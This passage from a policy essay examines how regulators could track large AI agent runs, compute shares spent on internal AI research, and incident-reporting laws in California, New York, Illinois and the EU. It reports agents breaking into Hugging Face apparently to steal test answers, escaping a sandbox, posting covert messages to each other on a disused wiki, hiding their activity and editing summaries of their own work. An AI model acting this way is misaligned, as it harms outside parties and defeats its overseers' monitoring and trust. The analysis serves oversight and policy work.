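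| Model version | To find the safety tests that apply | An unnamed internal model, replaced midway by a further trained version |
| Planned budget | To know about a large run before it ends | Nothing |
| Actual budget | To compare with the plan and with other runs | About 130 billion output tokens, or 300 billion for all problems |
| Concurrent agents | To see how much of the result may depend on agents working together | About 10,000 in the successful group, no total |
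| Duration | To judge how quickly anyone could have intervened | 88 hours, plus 17 for the proof in Lean |

The planned budget is the hardest item to fill in, because OpenAI did not know at launch which problem would take most of the work. A company could instead declare a ceiling at launch and report each increase. A regulator might learn more from the increases than from the original ceiling, because they would show when the staff began to think that the run was promising. The purpose would probably have to stay confidential, because OpenAI started its run in response to a rumor about someone else's results, and a public register of purposes would regularly supply such rumors.

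Most of the figures would be easy to get. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing inference by readiness and puts counting tokens for each request in the most ready category. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already count tokens for their customers and list reasoning tokens and cached tokens separately. Without a declaration, outsiders have to guess. At the price Willison used, the 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, less than a sixth of the guess in Latent Space.

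### Splitting, ordinary use and falling costs

If a law required a declaration for any run above 10 billion output tokens, a company could present the Navier–Stokes work as fourteen smaller runs to avoid declaring it. The Joint Research Centre sees the same weakness in training thresholds, since a developer can divide its work among several cloud providers. The law could instead add up all the work towards one goal, whatever the company calls its parts. If a company copies one group's findings into another group's prompts, as OpenAI did, the two groups' work belongs together, and the prompts are evidence of the link.

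This works for a developer that keeps honest records, but much less well for a customer who spreads a project over many accounts or a government that runs its own computers. Ansari found none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself.

Ordinary commercial use raises a different problem. Ord approximates the compute a model uses over its lifetime as:

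C ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of answers the model gives and I the number of tokens in each answer. The formula leaves out constant factors. With 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, deployment uses more compute than pre-training after 10 billion answers, and Ord believes that most commercial frontier models reach that number. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote 1.3% as many tokens as those 10 billion answers contain. Any limit on a model's total inference that is high enough to exempt popular chatbots would therefore not apply to the run.

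The limit would have to apply to a single run, and by that measure OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run stands out. At Willison's price, its agents used about $1.8 million of output tokens a day, about 250 times the $7,000 a day that marks the 90th percentile of the company's own researchers in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Goemans and colleagues doubt that dangerous uses would remain unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice from the compute alone, but a developer does not have to detect its own runs. Lawmakers could limit the duty to large developers, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends for frontier AI regulation in general. Most customers would then never have to fill in a form, but the rule would miss any customer who rents enough compute for a similar run.

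Falling costs are the most serious difficulty. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year. If that rate held for mathematics, a $6.5 million run would cost about $90,000 a year later and little more than $1,000 the year after. The estimate is very uncertain, and it drops to 27-fold without one outlying series. Even at that rate, a limit fixed in dollars would be useless within two years. A limit in tokens or FLOP would last longer but would also go out of date, because newer models need fewer tokens for the same result.

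A regulator could avoid fixed compute thresholds by asking each large developer to declare its ten biggest runs every quarter. The Joint Research Centre recommends something similar for training, with a threshold that picks out the top few models and that regulators keep reassessing. A ranking would keep showing companies' largest runs, but it would not track a particular danger. If designing a pathogen took one of the ten biggest runs this year, a run ranked thousandth might be enough two years later, and the developer would not have to declare it. The regulator would then have to rely on tests of what the model can do with a modest amount of compute.

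## The case for reporting how a company divides its compute

A rule that covered only the biggest runs would miss most of what agents do inside an AI company. On an ordinary day, they write training code, launch experiments and watch training runs for errors, in thousands of jobs too small to declare. The case for reporting shares of compute is that this routine work matters more than any single run, because it helps build the next model, which may then speed up work on the one after. A regulator could track this work by asking what share of a company's compute goes to agents doing AI research and whether that share is rising.

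### Fourteen ways to measure automation

The most detailed proposal is *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026), written mainly by researchers at GovAI. It aims to find out how far companies have automated AI research and development, and with what effects. Automation could bring dangerous capabilities sooner, but it could also speed up safety research. It could give people more time to check what agents do, or leave so few people in the process that hardly anyone checks. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets.

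Existing benchmarks are a poor guide to any of this. They mostly test software engineering, and a high score means that a model could do a task, not that a company lets it. The paper therefore proposes 14 metrics in four groups:

- Five come from experiments, such as tests of AI on research tasks, comparisons with human teams, and trials of whether a company's monitoring would catch an agent that sabotages its work.
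- Two come from surveys of staff, about how much AI speeds them up and how far it influences major decisions.
- Three come from daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how many defects AI-made work contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research.
- Four describe the organization: the number of researchers, the distribution of compute, the share of research spending that goes to compute, and the list of actions that AI may take without approval.

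Chan and colleagues don't argue that compute matters more than the other 13. They expect the metrics to be most useful in combination.

### Seven uses of compute

Metric 12, the distribution of compute, is the number of operations a company uses for each of seven activities: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. Mid-training is an additional stage between pre-training and post-training, usually on selected data. Post-training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Experimentation includes trial jobs that test research ideas. Internal inference runs the coding and research agents that staff use, and external deployment serves customers.

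If a company hands more of its research to agents, the share of its compute spent on internal inference should rise. The total amount of internal inference is not enough to detect this, since a growing company uses more compute for everything. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest comparing internal inference with external deployment. If both double, the company has probably just grown, but if internal inference grows much faster, automation is a more likely explanation.

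The paper rates the metric's feasibility as moderate to high. Companies probably already track their compute closely to control costs and plan infrastructure. Sorting it into categories is harder. The paper suggests that one automatic classifier could label the jobs on a company's chips and another the logs of its agents. Outsiders can estimate this division from a company's spending, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI, but these estimates lack detail.

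OpenAI's first report on research acceleration, from September 6, 2026, suggests that such sorting is practical. OpenAI divided its coding agents' tokens among six research phases defined by Epoch AI, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning used a minimal fraction of the tokens.

The same report gives figures on how OpenAI divided chips between models. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. Those three percentages imply that Astra's share of these chips fell from about 25% to 11%. So OpenAI can measure how it divides at least some of its compute each week.

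Metric 13 is simpler, because it needs only the accounts:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Total spending includes salaries, so compute's share of it should rise if agents take over work that people did. But the share also rises when a company pays for a bigger training run or when chips become more expensive.

### A company that triples its share of internal inference

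Suppose a company doubles its compute in a year, from 100 units to 200, and the share it uses for internal inference rises from 5% to 15%.

| Activity | Year 1, units | Year 2, units | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 | 30 | 20% to 15% |
| Mid-training | 5 | 10 | none |
| Post-training | 15 | 30 | none |
| Evaluation | 5 | 10 | none |
| Experimentation | 20 | 30 | 20% to 15% |
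| Internal inference | 5 | 30 | 5% to 15% |
| External deployment | 30 | 60 | none |

Internal inference's share of compute tripled, and the amount grew sixfold, from 5 units to 30. The company's overall growth would have raised it only to 10 units, so the other 20 come from a change in how the company works. Customers' use doubled, in line with the company's growth. For each unit that served customers, the company's own agents used a sixth of a unit in the first year and half a unit in the second. A regulator who saw only the total, or only the training compute, would have missed this change.

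The regulator still would not know what the agents did. They may have taken over AI research or worked on mathematics for a month. Also, if the second year's model needs half as many operations per token, the agents wrote 12 times as much text rather than six times. If it needs a tenth as many, a company could automate far more of its research while the share of its compute used for internal inference fell.

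The row for experimentation also doesn't show who launched the experiments. Its share of compute fell, but people may have launched most of the experiments in the first year and agents most of them in the second. Metric 12 would not show this change because it sorts compute only by activity. A company could fix this by recording whether a person or an agent launched each job.

The example also helps to compare this view with the case for declaring single runs. If one unit is 10^25 operations and OpenAI's model used a trillion parameters for each token, the output of the Navier–Stokes run took only about 0.026 units. The 30 units of internal inference would be enough to write the output of more than 1,000 such runs. Routine use can therefore easily use more compute than a famous run. But an annual table of shares would never have alerted anyone to the run, because its share would be too small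 to show after rounding.

### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI has published more about its agents' work than most companies have, in the September report and a second one on November 18. Both reports value the agents' tokens at list price rather than at OpenAI's own cost. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September amounts in the table.

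| Daily use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The reports also measure agents' time in eight-hour agent-workdays. In mid-August the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This means only that agents ran for about three times as many hours as people worked. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions against reading it as three additional researchers.

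The figure rose from 0.5 in May to 5.7 by the second report, but the measure had changed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) describes the later figure as agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day. If people work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about eight per human workday, so the increase since August was larger than the difference between the two published numbers.

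More than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over 10% were running at least 16, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In the September report, such counts are daily peaks and include subagents, the agents that other agents start.

OpenAI also estimated how often agents finish a research task on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models. The company warned that changes in which tasks researchers delegate may have affected the rates. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI's safety framework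 uses a very similar comparison to define when a model's ability to improve AI is "High".

None of these figures is a share of compute. OpenAI lists compute, data and human labor as other inputs to research and says its report focuses on coding agents. The dollar amounts measure tokens, so they leave out the experiments that agents launch. They cover the research organization, where OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as "researchers". The September report says its metrics include most but not all use of coding agents. The company also said its available compute had grown significantly since 2025. If compute grew faster than the agents' use of it, the agents' share would have fallen even though every number in the table rose.

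The published amounts don't give a total either. The $2,400 figure is the median, though some news reports call it the average. In October, a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day and another 40% used at least $2,400, so the average was at least $3,260. With 1,000 researchers, that minimum would come to about $6.5 million every two days, which is what the output tokens of the whole Navier–Stokes run would cost at Willison's price. There is no way to calculate a maximum, because one of the heaviest users could be running thousands of agents.

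The Navier–Stokes run is probably the best example of such extreme use, but it barely shows in these figures. It took place in September, between the August and October data. Even in the September data, a few researchers who start 10,000 agents hardly change a median or a 90th percentile, however much compute they use. They would have raised an average more noticeably. If 10,000 agents worked through the last 38 hours, they added 47,500 agent-workdays, or about 1.6 a day for each of 1,000 researchers over the month. This would have affected the average only if OpenAI counted them as coding agents, and it is unclear whether it did.

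### Proposals to make reporting compulsory

OpenAI wants the law to require such reports. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its June 2026 plan for federal regulation, describes early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in current systems. The September report says that OpenAI and other companies should have to track their progress toward RSI publicly, and the November report repeats the demand. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI asks Congress to include shared measures of that progress in mandatory national rules.

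Companies don't agree on what RSI means. OpenAI defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, which is already happening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that this has not happened yet. Agents' share of compute would be a natural indicator of RSI in OpenAI's sense, but much weaker evidence of RSI in Anthropic's sense, because people can direct any number of agents.

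Other developers have published less, and mostly about code. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase and that its engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said early in the year that AI generates half of Google's new code. Such percentages don't measure compute, because code that AI wrote in a minute counts the same as code that took a thousand agents a week.

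Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine its internal data from August 12 to October 29, including data on compute. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as concluding that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR needed compute data to rule out that explanation, which is a good argument for collecting such data.

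In Congress, the closest match to OpenAI's idea is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced in August. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, would track how well AI can do AI research by itself. It could also ask developers for internal metrics on AI-assisted development, such as estimates of how much work no human reviewed. Those metrics could presumably include compute. But companies would take part voluntarily, so the bill would not create the duty OpenAI proposes.

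Other bills would regulate developers more directly. The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would require audits that depend on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes a much stricter bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. In early November, after these proposals, Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, still thought that whether rules on frontier laboratories would get a serious hearing depended on the midterm elections.

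### Secrecy, categories and the choice of figures

Companies have good commercial reasons to keep these figures private. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of metric 12 as high because it shows rivals how much compute a company has and how productively it uses it. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

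The second reason is more persuasive for withholding research methods than for withholding seven percentages. Still, competitors could learn something from a sudden shift of compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect this metric confidentially and possibly publish only industry totals, whereas OpenAI has called for public reports. Industry totals also protect companies less than they seem to, since there are only a few frontier companies and each can subtract its own figures. Confidential reports to a regulator, with broad ranges for the public, seem like the better compromise. A range such as "10 to 20% for internal inference" would reveal little about any project but still show a change as large as the one in the invented example.

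Deciding which category compute belongs in is a harder problem. The Navier–Stokes run could count as evaluation or internal inference, and the programs its agents ran could count as experimentation. All of it could count as post-training if OpenAI later trained a model on the proofs. The classification of one run has little effect on the reported shares, but the classification of reinforcement learning has a large effect, because the model's many attempts at each problem are themselves inference. If the invented company reclassified a third of its second-year post-training as internal inference, its reported share for internal inference would rise from 15% to 20% even though its use of compute had not changed.

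Lorica raises a similar question about whether bans on RSI would cover somebody using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline. This ambiguity is a bigger problem for a ban than for a reporting rule, because under a ban the answer decides whether the company broke the law, while in a report it changes a percentage by a few points. A regulator could require each company to keep its categories consistent, explain them, and recalculate earlier years whenever it changes them. The trend within one company would then be informative, even if comparisons between companies remained doubtful.

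Such definitions would have to come before the duty to report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint on these grounds, saying that it lists obligations that must be met in sequence without stating their prerequisites.

As long as reporting is voluntary, companies also choose which figures to publish. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's September report unusually granular, but the report gives no total for compute, and the second report expressed agent-workdays differently. METR (2026) found in May that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Some skeptics suspect that companies exaggerate. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who accuses the big AI companies of joining in the hype about self-improvement. Chan and colleagues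 worry instead that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention.

A fixed list of reporting categories would prevent a company from leaving out categories it would rather not disclose. Records of chip use are also less subjective than surveys, though someone outside the company would still have to check them.

Even accurate figures for compute shares would lag behind current use. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics, unlike benchmarks, measure automation that has already happened. At OpenAI, daily use at the 90th percentile more than doubled between September and October, so an annual report could be badly out of date by the time a regulator read it.

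## The case for reporting incidents, and what incident laws leave out

A regulator could have every figure for a company's compute and still not know that the company's agents had attacked someone else's computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to their test. Earlier that year, OpenAI agents left messages for one another on a disused German wiki for about two months without approval.

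Some people conclude that governments need reports of unexpected events inside AI companies more than they need reports of compute use. The main statement of this view is Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), which the legal publication Lawfare ran within days of OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Companies know far more than governments about the technology and its risks, and they may be reluctant to disclose what goes wrong. Experts also disagree about how dangerous these systems are, and evidence from real incidents could settle some of those disagreements. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require AI companies to report incidents, but Arnold and Llerena concluded that these laws arguably do not cover the Hugging Face breach.

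### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
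- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one above the states' compute threshold. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted by the California Legislature, also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

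Only the category about deception could apply to the Hugging Face breach. The breach also looks like a cyberattack without oversight and an evasion of control, but it doesn't meet the thresholds for those categories because it injured nobody and did far less than a billion dollars in damage.

Under the injury requirement, if a thief copied all the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt. SB 53 uses a wider definition, which includes property damage from such a theft, to set out which employees have whistleblower protection, but not to set out what the company must report.

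Whether the breach meets the deception category depends on three conditions, and Arnold and Llerena find each open to dispute. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which may count as deceiving the developer, or they may only have been using every available means to solve the task. In July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. A later Reuters report by Varghese, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, describes an attempt to hide, which would strengthen the case for deception if the agents were hiding from OpenAI.

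According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law's condition about evaluations excludes the kind that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. On their reading, it does not cover this test, because OpenAI designed it to measure hacking skills on a set task, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading better fits the statute's wording, which excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

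The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the breach is too remote from mass injury or billion-dollar damage to meet it. A regulator could answer that the agents did two of the three things on the law's list, but would have to show that this made a disaster materially more likely. Often only an investigation can establish that. Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about the definition is that a company must know whether the risk increased before it has to report, although reports are meant to help officials find that out.

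### Deadlines

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
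| All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | AI Office |

All of these deadlines depend on the developer noticing the incident and judging that it qualifies. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, staff sort and investigate a possible incident, then analyze whether any law requires a report. The framework's risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal models only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model gets around oversight.

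A Californian developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Members of the public may also report incidents, so Hugging Face and the people who found the wiki posts could have filed reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

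### When the EU's duty begins

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of models with systemic risk, and OpenAI has also signed the whole Code of Practice, which adds the fixed deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the European Commission published a template for serious incident reports in November 2025, with guidance on what to include. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers, including for giving incomplete information, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

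The Act's weak point is that the duty to report incidents applies only to providers of models already on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, since Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Companies run their most demanding tests before release, so dangerous behavior may well show up first during this exempt period. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

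This argument is weaker than it looks for the Hugging Face incident. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the test involved an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released. If OpenAI already sold GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, Article 55 applied to it, and OpenAI would have to argue that an internal test of a released model is exempt too. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible. The Commission has not said publicly how it would treat an incident involving both released and unreleased models.

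### Who learned of the two events, and when

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing. OpenAI said on July 21 that its agents were responsible. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a statement KQED repeats, that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is not publicly known whether any rule required this contact.

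OpenAI's voluntary statement came sooner than California's SB 53 would have required, had it applied. OpenAI knew of the incident by July 21 at the latest, so it would have had until August 5 to tell the state. New York's 72-hour deadline would have ended on July 24. The statement was only a summary, and a fuller account followed on August 26. In the meantime, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026), a coalition of 15 states was pressing the company for answers that no incident law had clearly required it to give.

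OpenAI was much slower to acknowledge the wiki episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their findings on September 4, after counting roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. On September 5, the day its agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters had established that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything.

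OpenAI filed a report on the wiki with the European Commission. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed this in September but would not say when the report arrived. The date would show whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard. Nobody has said which duty the company reported under. The Next Web found no deadline in the Code of Practice that clearly applied, because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. California's law doesn't clearly cover the incident either. A private channel between agents might count as subverting OpenAI's monitoring, but only if it involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe.

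### What a report has to contain

A critical safety incident report needs only four items in all three states: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to. The table compares these requirements with the facts that would matter most in a run with many agents.

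| Fact | Required in a state report? | What outsiders learned about the two events |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | No | Hundreds at Hugging Face, according to California's attorney general |
| Model version | No, only whether the incident involved internal use | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, unreleased model at Hugging Face |
| Compute used | No | About 17,600 actions at Hugging Face, which do not convert into an amount of compute |
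| Duration | No, only the date | About two and a half days inside Hugging Face, about two months on the wiki |
| Messages between agents | No | At least 17,000 posts on the wiki, where researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history |

Much of the right-hand column comes from Hugging Face, outside researchers and a lawsuit. A developer could include all five facts in its short statement, but a report without any of them would still comply. The wiki messages are available only because the agents happened to choose a site that keeps old versions of its pages. If they had used a channel inside OpenAI's own systems, only OpenAI could have recovered them.

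The EU seems to expect more detail. Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. But a company can describe its new safeguards in detail without saying how many agents got past the old ones.

Arnold and Llerena also find that the state reports contain too little information. They think officials should be able to ask about the Hugging Face incident how hard it was to get out of the test environment, what OpenAI had told the agents to do, and which safeguards it had switched off. Officials should also be able to ask how long it took to detect the breach, stop it and warn the victim, and whether anything similar had happened before. These are good questions, but they don't cover how many agents there were or how much compute they used.

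California's complaint against OpenAI includes an example of why those numbers matter. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that an agent got out of its test environment during a training run on September 20, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Two hours is a short time for one agent, but a group the size of the Navier–Stokes one would do 2,500 agent-workdays of activity in that time.

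New York could fix part of this by using its power to add reporting requirements. The New York State Senate text gives "post-critical safety incident information" as an example of what could be required. The office in charge could therefore ask for the number of agents or the duration once an incident qualifies. It probably could not change which incidents qualify, because the statute defines them.

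### Counting incidents in California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. Both claims rest on laws much more general than SB 53. He is seeking an injunction, an order to abate the alleged nuisance, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the competition law proved at trial.

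According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators of more than 80. If the 27 are among the 80, OpenAI had left more than 50 out of its public reports. No court has tested these allegations. The state also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

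OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

The "more than 80" presumably counts events or tests in which something went wrong. IBTimes UK warns that it does not mean 80 successful attacks, and it can't be a number of agents, because TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the Hugging Face attack alone allegedly involved hundreds. It is still unclear what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack could be counted as one event, as hundreds of escapes by individual agents, or as about 17,600 actions. The wiki could be one incident that lasted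 two months or a separate incident for each group of agents that used it.

OpenAI's reports have the same ambiguity. In September the company published six accounts of unexpected model behavior. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that one of these accounts covers 27 instances of a model editing summaries of its own work, which are unrelated to the 27 in the complaint. A company that reports each instance separately would look far worse than one that groups them, even if their agents behaved identically.

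From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Similar reports begin in New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. California's law, SB 53, does not specify how to divide a long event with many agents into incidents, so any totals in the state's report will depend on how each company chose to count. They may also be close to zero because the law defines incidents so narrowly.

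A count of incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how much work the agents did. If OpenAI lost control 80 times in 1,000 tests, its problem is very different from that of a company that lost control 80 times in a million. OpenAI says its six reports do not show how often such behavior occurs. To work out a rate, a regulator would need the number of runs, agent-workdays or tokens over the same period, much as aviation authorities compare accidents with hours flown. For this purpose, incidents and compute should be reported together. If incidents rose from 80 to 160 in a year while the amount of agent work grew tenfold, the number of incidents per hour of work would have fallen, but outsiders would still have suffered twice as many incidents.

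Incident reporting also leaves out runs that go well. The Navier–Stokes run hurt nobody, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the agents deceived anyone. It would not trigger an incident report under any of the four laws, even with a hundred times the compute. Leaving out such runs is sensible if the aim is to learn from failures, but less helpful to a government that wants to know what the largest groups of agents can now do.

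### Proposals for wider duties

Arnold and Llerena want AI developers to report incidents that would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest reporting three kinds of information: anything unexpected, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would always count theft of a model or loss of control, even if it caused no harm. Under this test, OpenAI would clearly have had to report the Hugging Face incident, and almost certainly the wiki incident. The Navier–Stokes proof might count as unexpected, but mathematics is not one of the dangerous fields. Arnold and Llerena would also give governments more regular information about unreleased models and let agencies refine the rules as they learn which events matter.

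Two bills in Congress would partly do this. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would have the Department of Commerce select models by their capabilities and would give developers seven days to report incidents. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, reportable events would include attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of weights, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself, even if no one is injured. Under the last criterion, a company might have to report a successful research run if its agents had made a large improvement to the company's next model.

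The FRONTIER Act, the July bill that would require audits, would also set one national standard for reporting incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be federalized. The three states have partly prepared for this, because each can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of its own.

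Meanwhile, OpenAI has written its own disclosure rules. It promised a framework when it acknowledged the wiki episode, and on September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with the six reports. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, but it sets no deadline for complex ones.

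The framework covers behavior that harms nobody, which the state laws mostly leave out. Each report is meant to explain what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the problem and what it will do next. Two of the first six reports are about agents that used outside services to share information or files with each other, so OpenAI now treats unapproved communication between agents as worth disclosing.

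But the lack of a deadline for complex cases is a serious gap. OpenAI told Reuters that the Hugging Face breach would have counted as complex, so the company has promised speed only for less important incidents. It can also change the framework or decide that a case is not worth publishing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and is working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government.

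### Cost, confidentiality and candid testing

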